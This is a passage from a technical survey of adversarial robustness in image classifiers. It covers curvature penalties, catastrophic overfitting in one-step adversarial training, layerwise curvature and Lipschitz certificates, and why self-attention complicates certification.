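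On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the larger LLR network had a robust accuracy of 52.8% under the paper's strongest attack. Adversarial training reached 49.8% with the same architecture and activation, and TRADES reached 50.5%. Of 49 models tested with AutoAttack, the LLR network was the only one whose robust accuracy was not lower than originally reported.

On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% robust accuracy with two search steps per update, while adversarial training reached 39.7% with 30 steps. LLR took 7 hours to train and adversarial training took 36 on the same number of chips. But at ε = 16/255, both methods had about 6% robust accuracy, and LLR had much lower clean accuracy (51.2% against 64.1%).

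Adversarial training needed more search steps than LLR on CIFAR-10. With one or two PGD steps, it produced networks with 0.0% robust accuracy, while four steps gave 45.9% and sixteen gave 46.1%. LLR reached 44.5% with two steps, even without its steepness term. This suggests that low curvature also helps by keeping an attack with few steps accurate while the network trains.

### When one-step training collapses

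The least computationally demanding form of adversarial training generates its examples with FGSM, which needs only one extra gradient per update. It often works well at first and then fails abruptly. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports such a failure in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. It had become robust to the attack used in training but not to stronger attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

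Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how linear the loss was by taking the cosine of the angle between its gradient at a picture and its gradient at a random point within the allowed distance. They call the average of this cosine gradient alignment. It is 1 if the loss is linear over that distance and close to 0 if the two gradients are nearly at right angles. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Until then, the average loss under PGD, which takes many steps, had never been more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, which takes one.

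Wong, Rice and Kolter, who named the phenomenon, had recommended starting FGSM from a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this only raised the largest ε at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was again 0%. Wong and colleagues thought random starts helped by making the training examples more varied. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with PGD but forced every pixel value to change by exactly ε, up or down. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so the reduced variety did no harm.

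The researchers' simpler explanation was that a random start makes the final change shorter on average, equivalent to about 7/255 per pixel value instead of 8/255, and a linear estimate is more accurate over a shorter distance. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. With a step of 8/255 and no random start, it reached only 36.4%, even though the researchers stopped training early in all three cases.

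They also produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the picture. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise. Slight noise in the picture then switched on many ReLUs and changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to individual filters.

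To prevent the collapse, GradAlign adds one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. Unlike CURE's penalty, this one ignores the length of the gradient, so training can't reduce it just by making the loss less steep. The FGSM examples push the network towards robustness, and GradAlign keeps them effective. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255, and also in a run of 200 epochs. But training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone, because optimizing the penalty requires differentiating a gradient.

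Later penalties had the same goal. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalizes the error of the linear estimate, as LLR does, and also rescales the attack step. In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced ELLE, another linearity penalty for one-step training. *SORA* (2026) lists other approaches that do not change the shape of the loss, including stronger random noise, better starting points for the attack, and a 2025 method that sets the step size for each picture by how similar the noise is to the gradient direction.

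### What causes the collapse?

The loss of linearity explains why FGSM stops finding useful examples, but not why training makes the network so non-linear. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) suggests that the data are partly responsible. Its experiments marked each picture with a simple pattern that revealed the correct class. Networks trained on these pictures collapsed at smaller values of ε than networks trained on the original ones. The paper proposes that robust features are complicated and hard to learn, and that by collapsing, a network can rely on easy, fragile features instead. The experiments show that such features can trigger a collapse, but it is harder to establish whether they do so in ordinary datasets, because nobody can cleanly separate the robust features of a real picture from the fragile ones.

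Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked for the cause in the weights. Pan repeated FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every 100 batches, along with a running average that counts recent values more heavily. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With the averaged weights, robust accuracy stayed at 44–46% throughout.

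Pan then tested weights along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, generating new FGSM examples at each point. Relative to their starting values, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by 69–77%. Once training has drifted away from the robust weights, lowering the loss therefore does almost nothing to bring it back.

In finer measurements, the cosine of the angle between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and robust accuracy dropped only after that. The two directions would be the same on a linear loss, so the loss was probably becoming non-linear before the network lost its robustness. This supports Andriushchenko and Flammarion's account of how the collapse happens. It is also compatible with the other two explanations, which concern why the weights move into the non-linear region and why they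 stay there.

During the collapse, about 16% of the previously robust pictures became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median one, and those with the smallest margins tended to be first. Measured accuracy rose to 86% under PGD with three small steps, an attack too weak to reveal the collapse.

Pan's remedy is to check robust accuracy on held-out pictures after each epoch and reset the weights to their running average if that accuracy falls more than eight points below its best value. The reset works only if the averaged weights stay robust, and with plain FGSM training they eventually lose robustness too. Pan therefore combined the reset with a training loss that penalizes differences between the logits of each clean picture and its altered version. This penalty measures how steep the network is in the direction of the attack, not how curved it is. Without the reset, two of four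 CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and with it none did.

The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Pan took all the figures except those for the new method from an existing benchmark.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| ELLE (linearity penalty) | 32.5% | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| GradAlign (linearity penalty) | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
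| LIET (2025) | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| Many-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

GradAlign scores more than ten points higher than plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 but 2.5 points lower than many-step training. ELLE's results on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed despite the penalty. Keeping the loss linear can prevent one-step training from failing, but the methods that explicitly enforce linearity are no longer the strongest.

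Pan's evidence is limited. Four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In another run, the network lost its robustness on test pictures while its accuracy on the held-out pictures stayed high, so the check would have missed this loss.

### Straighter paths through video

Adversarially trained networks also have lower "curvature" in another sense. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) fed videos to image networks one frame at a time and recorded a layer's activations for each frame. These activations form a path, and they measured how sharply it turns. If xₜ is the vector of activations for frame t, the curvature at that frame is the angle between xₜ − xₜ₋₁ and xₜ₊₁ − xₜ, and they averaged this angle over the video. Earlier research had found that natural videos follow a straighter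 path in human perception than in raw pixels.

This measure differs from the curvature of the loss or the logits with respect to the input, because even a linear function, whose input Hessian is zero, can change the angle. If the picture moves by (1, 0) from the first frame to the second and by (0, 1) from the second to the third, its path turns by 90°. The linear function x₁ + x₂ changes by 1 both times, so its path is straight, while x₁ − x₂ changes by 1 and then by −1, so its path reverses.

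In ordinarily trained classifiers, the paths in the last layer before the logits were generally more curved than the raw pixel paths. Adversarial training made them straighter in every comparison, and usually straighter than the pixel paths. Among ResNet-50 networks, training against larger ℓ∞ changes gave straighter paths. ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 tended to be more accurate under one of AutoAttack's PGD attacks when their paths were straighter. The probability an adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave the correct class also varied less from frame to frame.

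The effect did not appear in networks that divide a picture into regions or predict the next video frame. A straight path would not help these networks, since their correct output changes with every frame. The effect also did not appear in networks designed to withstand image corruption or small shifts of the picture.

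## How can curvature be bounded layer by layer, and what can such a bound prove?

A curvature bound calculated from the weights alone would hold for every input, whereas adversarial training and curvature penalties act at or near the training images and guarantee nothing about other inputs. Such a bound can be calculated layer by layer because the chain rule builds a network's derivatives from those of its layers.

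### A chain of one-number functions

Suppose a network is a chain of L functions f₁, …, f_L, each taking one number and returning one number. Its slope f′ is the product of the layers' slopes, so log|f′| is the sum of their logarithms. The derivative of log|f′| is f″/f′, whose absolute value is the normalized curvature C (leaving out the small constant ε). Differentiating the ith term of the sum gives f_i″/f_i′ times the rate at which layer i's input changes with x. That rate is the product of the slopes of the layers before it. Therefore

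C ≤ Σ_i C_i · |f₁′| · |f₂′| ⋯ |f_{i−1}′|

where C_i is layer i's own normalized curvature. It is an inequality because terms of opposite sign can cancel.

Srinivas and colleagues print this result with the product running up to layer i, but it should stop at layer i − 1. For a single softplus layer with β = 10, the slope at t = 0 is 0.5 and the second derivative is 2.5, so the normalized curvature is 5. The printed formula multiplies this by the layer's own slope and gives 2.5, which is too low. The proof in their appendix has the correct product until its last lines. The error has no effect if one replaces every slope with its largest possible value, because the largest slope of softplus is 1.

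Linear layers have no curvature, so they affect the bound only through their slopes. For example, a network might have three linear maps of slope w, each followed by a softplus layer with a normalized curvature of at most β. The slopes before the first, second and third softplus layers multiply to at most w, w² and w³, so the bound is β(w + w² + w³).

| β | w | Bound on C | Highest true value of C |
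|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 140 | 20.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The bound is proportional to β, but it grows much faster with the steepness of the linear maps, especially in deeper networks. With 20 such pairs of layers and w = 2, the bound would be about two million times β.

The bound is too high even in this small network because it uses each unit's maximum normalized curvature in its own term and its maximum slope in the terms for later layers. A softplus unit can't reach both at once. Its normalized curvature is near β only where its slope is near zero, and a slope near zero shrinks the later layers' terms. With w = 1, the exact sum is β(1 − s₁s₂s₃), where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the slopes of the softplus units, so it never exceeds β.

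### What goes wrong with many inputs

A layer with several outputs has one Hessian per output. Stacked together, they form a three-dimensional array of numbers, a third-order tensor, whose spectral norm is hard to compute. Srinivas and colleagues therefore "unfold" it, which means laying its slices end to end to make a matrix. A 3 × 3 × 3 tensor, for example, becomes a 9 × 3 matrix. The spectral norm of the matrix is easy to compute and never smaller than that of the tensor. Their result, with the product corrected, is

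C ≤ Σ_i n_i · C_i · ‖J₁‖ · ‖J₂‖ ⋯ ‖J_{i−1}‖

Here J_j is the matrix of layer j's first derivatives and n_i is the width of layer i.

This bound is usually far too high. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 picture has 65,536 outputs, so its term includes a factor of 65,536. Multiplying the norms also treats each layer as if it stretches most in the direction that the previous layers stretched. Suppose one layer multiplies two inputs by 2 and ½, and the next multiplies them by ½ and 2. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound allows a stretch of 4, but the two layers together leave the inputs unchanged.

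The formula can also be too low, so it is not a valid bound. Consider a network with one input, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = softplus(x) + softplus(−x), with β = 10

The first layer turns x into (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2. The two units each have a normalized curvature of at most 10, so the formula gives a bound of 2 × 10 × √2, or about 28. But at x = 0.01, f has a slope of 0.05 and a second derivative of 4.99, so its normalized curvature is about 100. At x = 0, the two slopes cancel and the normalized curvature is infinite.

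The proof fails where it replaces a sum over units with the length of the whole gradient. When a layer has more than one unit, the units' contributions to the gradient can cancel while their contributions to the Hessian add up. This can't happen in a chain of single units, because the slopes only multiply. No width factor can fix the proof, since any smooth function has infinite normalized curvature at the bottom of a rounded dip.

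The error matters less for the networks Srinivas and colleagues trained, because they measured curvature directly and penalized a simpler sum of layer terms instead of the bound. But a guarantee has to start from the Hessian without the division.

### Bounding the Hessian itself

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, found an exact formula for the Hessian of a logit z in a fully connected network, with one term per hidden layer:

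∇²z = Σ_I B_Iᵀ D_I B_I

B_I holds the derivatives of the inputs to layer I's units with respect to the picture. D_I is a diagonal matrix in which each unit's entry is the second derivative of its activation function times the derivative of the logit with respect to its output. A layer therefore adds a lot of curvature if its units have sharply curved activation functions, respond strongly to the picture and strongly affect the logit. Replacing each factor with its largest possible value bounds the curvature for every picture, without unfolding or a width factor.

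Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid second derivatives altogether. They bound the curvature constant, which limits how fast the matrix of first derivatives can change. Let h(x) = f(g(x)), and write D for the matrix of first derivatives. The chain rule gives Dh(x) = Df(g(x))·Dg(x). Between two inputs x and y, this product changes by

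Df(g(x))·[Dg(x) − Dg(y)] + [Df(g(x)) − Df(g(y))]·Dg(y)

Let L be a function's Lipschitz constant and K its curvature constant. For inputs a distance of 1 apart, the first part is at most L_f·K_g. In the second part, g moves the input of f by at most L_g, so Df changes by at most K_f·L_g, and multiplying by Dg brings in another L_g. Hence

K_h ≤ L_f·K_g + K_f·L_g²

One can apply this rule one layer at a time, from first to last. In the example with β = 10 and w = 2, each linear map and its softplus together have a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a curvature constant of (β/4)w² = 10. The bound is 10 after one such pair, 2 × 10 + 10 × 2² = 60 after two, and 2 × 60 + 10 × 4² = 280 after three. The true maximum of the second derivative after three pairs is about 49.

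If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the distance between two inputs, we can set every L to 1, and the bound becomes the sum of the layers' curvature constants. For w = 1, the bound is 2.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 7.5 with β = 10, and 0.75 with β = 1.

For a layer with weight matrix W followed by softplus, the curvature constant is at most β/4 times the spectral norm of W times the length of W's longest row. A step of length 1 changes the input of any unit by at most the length of that row, and the unit's slope then changes by at most β/4 times the change in its input.

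Entesari and colleagues also tighten the Lipschitz constants used in the recursion. Their method treats an activation with slopes between 0 and 1 as the linear function t/2 plus a remainder with slopes between −½ and ½. For the layer x − softplus(x), adding the Lipschitz constants of the two terms gives a bound of 2. Separating out the linear half gives |1 − ½| + ½ = 1, the exact constant.

The recursion covers convolutions, networks with several outputs and residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input. Singla and Feizi's bound handles one output at a time and doesn't cover residual layers. The recursion also works for activations like ELU, whose slope is continuous but has a kink, though not for ReLU.

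### From a curvature constant to a guaranteed radius

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change smaller than a stated size can alter the network's answer. Let F be the correct class's logit minus a rival's, so the network prefers the correct class as long as F is positive. Let m be the value of F at the picture (the margin), g the length of its gradient there, and K its curvature constant. After a step of length r, the gradient is at most Kr longer than at the start, so

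F(x + δ) ≥ m − g·r − ½K·r²

The right-hand side stays positive until

r = (√(g² + 2Km) − g) / K

This bound has the same form as the earlier quadratic bound on the fooling distance, which required the loss to be exactly quadratic. Because K limits the curvature everywhere, this bound is proven without that assumption. With more than two classes, one calculates r for each rival class and takes the smallest.

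The simpler certificate uses only the Lipschitz constant L of F. The margin can shrink by at most L per unit of distance, so the answer is safe within m/L. With m = 1, g = 0.1 and L = 1, the certificates are:

| Information used | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant only | 1.00 |
| Gradient and K = 0.75 | 1.51 |
| Gradient and K = 7.5 | 0.50 |

The two values of K are the bounds for the three-layer chain with w = 1, at β = 1 and β = 10. In this case, the smoother activation triples the certified radius.

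Entesari and colleagues derived a condition for the curvature certificate to be the larger one, which simplifies to K ≤ 2L(L − g)/m. The right-hand side is 1.8 in the example. The curvature certificate does best where the network's slope at the picture, g, is much smaller than its Lipschitz constant, L. If g equals L, the curvature certificate can never be the larger one.

The two limits can be combined, because the gradient norm at distance r is at most the smaller of g + Kr and L. This gives a certified radius of m/L + (L − g)²/(2KL), provided g + Kr reaches L before the margin could fall to zero. The radius is 1.54 for K = 0.75 and 1.05 for K = 7.5, so even a loose curvature bound certifies a larger radius than the Lipschitz bound alone, which gives m/L.

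The curvature constant K also limits how much a gradient-based explanation can change, since the gradient of F can change by at most Kr over a distance r. With K = 0.75 and a gradient of length g = 0.1, a step of 0.1 can change the gradient by up to 75% of its length and turn it by up to 49°. With K = 7.5, a step of 0.01 can do the same. A smaller gradient at the picture therefore enlarges the radius within which the label is guaranteed to stay the same, but shrinks the radius within which the saliency map is guaranteed to stay similar.

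The same reasoning can prove that an adversarial example exists. A step of length r in the direction in which F falls fastest lowers F by at least g·r − ½K·r². If this reaches m for some r, a step of that length must change the label. Entesari and colleagues used both kinds of proof on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 56.19% clean accuracy. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, about 0.14, they proved that 47.16% of the test pictures were classified correctly and could not be fooled. They also proved that another 6.45% were classified correctly but could be fooled, so robust accuracy could not exceed 49.74%. PGD gave a slightly tighter upper limit by lowering accuracy to 48.46%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 47.16% and 48.46%, an unusually narrow range.

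### Certificates for small networks

Singla and Feizi calculate their certificates by optimization instead of a formula. They look for the point on the decision boundary nearest to the picture x₀, which is normally intractable because F is neither convex nor concave. Their method minimizes ½‖x − x₀‖² + ηF(x) for a chosen number η. The Hessian of the first term has all eigenvalues equal to 1, so if η is small enough relative to the curvature bound, adding the second term can't make any eigenvalue negative. The problem is then convex, and ordinary methods solve it. Each such η gives a safe radius, and the method keeps the largest.

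If the solution for that η lies on the boundary, it is the closest adversarial example. When networks were trained with a penalty on the curvature bound, this happened for 44% of MNIST images in a two-layer network and 20% in a four-layer network. Without the penalty, it happened for 2% and 0.01%.

For the main comparison, Singla and Feizi combined the penalty with adversarial training. The other methods limit the range of values that each unit can take. The table shows each method's certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58.

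| Dataset and depth | Clean accuracy, curvature method | Certified, curvature method | Certified, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 98.68% | 69.79% | 44.96% |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 97.43% | 57.78% | 44.74% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 95.60% | 53.19% | 44.66% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 layers | 80.31% | 54.39% | 48.61% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 layers | 78.39% | 53.4% | 48.69% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 layers | 75.61% | 49.6% | 48.08% |

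The advantage shrinks with depth, as expected of a bound that multiplies the norms of successive layers. Without a curvature penalty in training, the bound soon becomes useless. The average certified radius on MNIST fell from 0.49 for two-layer networks to 0.07 for three layers and 0.005 for four, while CROWN, a method based on slope bounds, certified 0.25 and 0.20 for the two deeper networks. With the penalty, the curvature certificate for the four-layer network averaged 1.05, compared with 0.41 for CROWN, and clean accuracy dropped by only one percentage point.

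The penalty lowers the curvature and makes the bound on it more accurate. Singla and Feizi compared the bound with the largest Hessian eigenvalue they could find on test pictures. The gap was wide in ordinary deep networks and much narrower in penalized ones. When they bounded the curvature only near each picture, the average radius of an ordinary two-layer network rose from 0.50 to 0.58, but there was little difference in penalized or deeper networks.

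Singla and Feizi also found that PGD adversarial training left these small networks highly curved. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers curvature, but they measured the Hessian of the loss on a random sample of pictures, whereas Singla and Feizi measured the curvature of differences between logits and took the highest value over all test pictures. The two findings are compatible because adversarial training can lower the typical curvature of the loss without lowering the worst-case curvature of the logits, on which a certificate depends.

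Singla and Feizi left CIFAR-10 out of their main comparison because shallow, fully connected networks do badly on it. Entesari and colleagues included convolutional networks. They trained with a penalty on their curvature bound and a loss that encourages large margins. They compared the results with CRM, which limits the Lipschitz constant, and SLL, a residual layer that is 1-Lipschitz by design.

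| Network | Training | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 convolutional, 2 dense layers | Standard | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| | Curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| 6 dense layers | Standard | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| | Curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
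| 1-Lipschitz, 4 layers | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| | SLL and curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The last two rows test most directly what the curvature penalty adds, because both networks are already 1-Lipschitz. The penalty raised certified accuracy at every radius, by 1.6 points at the smallest and 5.1 at the largest, but lowered clean accuracy by 4 points. In the convolutional network, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by nearly 19 points compared with standard training.

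The bounds remain loose partly because the constant must hold for every pair of inputs. A certificate for one picture only requires comparing that picture with every other input. Entesari and colleagues call the constant for this narrower comparison an anchored constant. For tanh, the ordinary Lipschitz constant is 1, but the constant anchored at x = 2 is below 0.582 because the function is nearly flat there. On MNIST networks of various depths, anchoring gave much lower bounds on both the Lipschitz and the curvature constants.

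### How these results compare with the best certificates

Larger networks have since certified far more, using Lipschitz constants alone. In their 2026 tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues describe the usual design, which makes every layer 1-Lipschitz, often with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve all distances. The product of the layers' constants is then 1 at any depth. The certified radius is the margin divided by √2, because a step of length r can raise one logit and lower another by r/√2 each. Checking a picture takes a single pass through the network.

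*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design up to two billion weights. Its training method keeps the weight matrices orthogonal as it updates them. To combine information from different parts of the image, the network shifts some of its channels by one position, which takes almost no computation and preserves distances. The table compares LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 with BRONet, a 2025 network of the same family, and with the dense network of Entesari and colleagues.

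| Network | Weights | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature penalty (2024) | 4M | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt with generated training pictures | 512M | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt certified 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255, with 57.0% clean accuracy. A version trained for a radius of 1 certified 22.4% at that radius.

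Network size probably explains much of the gap on CIFAR-10. Entesari and colleagues measured 45.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 for an SLL network with one million weights, while Hu and colleagues list 64.8% for one with 236 million. Neither paper tests a curvature certificate on a network as large as the second, so we don't know how much it would add at that size.

LipNeXt shows that a network can be certifiably robust without a finite curvature constant. Its activation replaces some inputs with their absolute values, which puts a kink at zero, so curvature certificates don't apply. A limit on the network's steepness is enough to prove that small changes to an input won't change the predicted label. But it doesn't limit how much the gradient changes, so it can't prove that saliency maps are stable.

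The main alternative is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, and each prediction takes many passes through the network. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two best approaches for ℓ2 changes. On MNIST, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25. This is not directly comparable to Singla and Feizi's 69.79%, which is for a larger radius of 1.58. Singla and Feizi also proved that smoothing limits a network's curvature.

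Later work bounds curvature for other purposes. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) bounds the Hessian within a given region to calculate which outputs a network can produce there. It found that using the gradient gives tighter bounds than a Lipschitz constant alone when the region is small enough. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) goes one derivative further and bounds, layer by layer, how fast the Hessian can change, so a certificate can use the actual Hessian at the picture. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the second and third derivatives of networks that help prove a controlled machine will settle into a stable state. Its intermediate layers are 1-Lipschitz, so their slopes drop out of the sums, as in the recursion of Entesari and colleagues.

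### Why self-attention breaks the scheme

Both the Lipschitz product and the curvature recursion need a finite Lipschitz constant for every layer. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved that standard self-attention, the central operation of transformers, doesn't have one. Srinivas and colleagues leave attention out of their analysis.

The trouble comes from the attention weights. A layer calculates them by applying softmax to products between tokens, the vectors that represent the patches. Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, with values 0, t and −t, and all the layer's trained weights are 1. The first token's output is the average of x₁, x₂ and x₃ with weights proportional to exp(x₁x₁), exp(x₁x₂) and exp(x₁x₃). At x₁ = 0, the three weights are equal and the output is 0. If x₁ increases slightly, the weights shift towards t and away from −t, and the slope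 of the output is

1/3 + 2t²/3

This is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and no single number bounds it for all t.

Real pictures have bounded pixel values, so the constant is finite in practice. For tokens of limited size, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proved that the constant is at most C√n, where n is the number of tokens and C depends on the layer's weights and the size limit. Measurements on the language models BERT and GPT-2 showed slower growth, roughly as the fourth root of n, which is 3.7 for 196 tokens, compared with 14 for √n. But a certificate for a whole transformer has to limit the size of the tokens at every layer and multiply the layers' bounds together. Layer normalization, which rescales each token to a standard spread, keeps tokens small, but Brau and colleagues point out that it amplifies changes without limit when a token's entries are almost equal.

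One solution is to replace the product of two tokens with the negative squared distance between them, so that distant tokens get almost no weight. In the example, the slope then stays below 1.7 for every t. This version, called L2 attention, is Lipschitz if the layer applies the same linear map to both tokens before comparing them, but not for arbitrary weights. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), its Lipschitz bound depends on the number of tokens but not on their size. LipsFormer, a 2023 design, compares tokens by the angle between them and replaces layer normalization with a version that only subtracts the mean. Its designers aimed to make training stable and did not report certified accuracy.

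Certified accuracy has been much lower with attention than without it. In *LipShiFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) list results at 36/255 for their own network and for CertViT, a transformer with L2 attention. Their network keeps the overall layout of a vision transformer but replaces attention with shifts. The third column of figures is for a residual network.

| Dataset | CertViT (L2 attention) | LipShiFT (shifts) | Residual network |
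|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.1% | 65.2% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.1% | 35.8% | 50.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2.3% | 28.1% | 37.0% |

CertViT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher than LipShiFT's (75.1% against 73.6%), so the difference lies mainly in how much can be proved from each network's bound. LipShiFT's figures need some caution because Menon and colleagues multiply their Lipschitz bound by one minus the dropout rate, the share of units switched off at random during training. That is valid only if the network scales down its activations by the same factor when it is used.

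Lipschitz bounds for language models can become very large. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers with 145 million weights to predict the next token of internet text. With a Lipschitz bound below 10, accuracy was 21.2%, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which would certify a radius of about 10⁻²⁶⁴ for a margin of 1. Despite this enormous bound, the network's activations stayed small. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

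*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer that is provably 1-Lipschitz in each token when the others are held fixed, and has a finite Lipschitz constant when the others change. The paper's result is theoretical and concerns which functions such a network can represent. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's predictions, so it works with any architecture, including transformers.

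## Which changes to the architecture lower curvature?

The layerwise bounds depend on how sharply the activations bend and how steep the linear layers are, and a network's designer can limit both. Srinivas and colleagues built their low-curvature neural network (LCNN) on this idea, mainly to save computation. A penalty on the input Hessian requires differentiating second derivatives at every training step, and even CURE's finite-difference version takes two backward passes. LCNN's penalty depends only on a few numbers stored in the layers, so training needs only one ordinary backward pass per step.

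### A softplus that stays at zero

The slope of softplus is σ(βt), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), and its second derivative is βσ(βt)(1 − σ(βt)). Dividing the second derivative by the slope gives a normalized curvature of β(1 − σ(βt)), which never exceeds β, so a small β guarantees that the activation has low curvature.

But a small β also raises the output. At t = 0, softplus equals (log 2)/β, which is 6.9 for β = 0.1. Applying softplus again gives (log 3)/β, and n applications in a row give (log(n + 1))/β, or about 29 for 18 layers. This offset grows without limit as β approaches zero, so plain softplus cannot approach a well-behaved linear layer.

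Centered softplus subtracts the offset:

s₀(t) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βt)) − log 2/β

The output at zero is now zero for every β, however many layers are stacked. Subtracting a constant changes neither the slope nor the second derivative. For small β, s₀(t) is close to t/2 + βt²/8, so it tends to the line t/2 as β goes to 0, and it tends to ReLU as β grows.

| Input t | ReLU | Softplus, β = 0.1 | Centered, β = 0.1 | Centered, β = 1000 |
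|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 6.44 | −0.49 | −0.0007 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.93 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.44 | 0.51 | 0.9993 |

LCNN learns a separate β for each activation layer during training, so a layer can settle anywhere between a straight line and a near-ReLU.

Centering probably matters less in a ResNet-18 than in a bare stack of activations, because batch normalization follows every convolution in a ResNet-18. It subtracts each channel's mean, which removes most of any constant offset.

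### Limiting the steepness of the linear layers

For fully connected layers, LCNN uses spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image generators. It divides the weight matrix by its spectral norm, so the layer cannot increase the distance between two inputs.

A convolution is also multiplication by a matrix, but for a layer with 64 channels in and out on a 32 × 32 picture, that matrix has over four billion entries. Miyato and colleagues instead rearranged the filter weights into a much smaller matrix and used its norm, which can differ from the norm of the convolution. For a single 3 × 3 filter whose nine weights are all 1/3, the rearranged matrix has a norm of 1, yet the filter multiplies a uniform picture by 3 away from the edges. LCNN uses a later method by Ryu and colleagues, which runs power iteration by alternately applying the convolution and its transpose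 to an array shaped like a picture, without building the large matrix.

During training, batch normalization subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. After training, it uses stored averages of both, so it multiplies each channel by a fixed number. Its spectral norm is the largest of these numbers, which is one divided by the smallest standard deviation. For example, standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2 give multipliers of 2, 1 and 0.5, so the norm is 2.

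Srinivas and colleagues first divided these layers by their norm too, which would change the multipliers to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The networks diverged or failed to train. One possible reason is that centered softplus with a small β roughly halves its input. If no linear layer can amplify the signal, 18 such activations in a row would shrink it by a factor of more than 260,000.

They therefore let each batch normalization layer amplify its input by up to a learned cap, γ. The layer multiplies its normalized version by γ or by its original norm, whichever is smaller. With γ = 1.5, the multipliers in the example are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. LCNN learns a separate cap for each layer, whereas Gouk and colleagues had earlier used one cap for a whole network.

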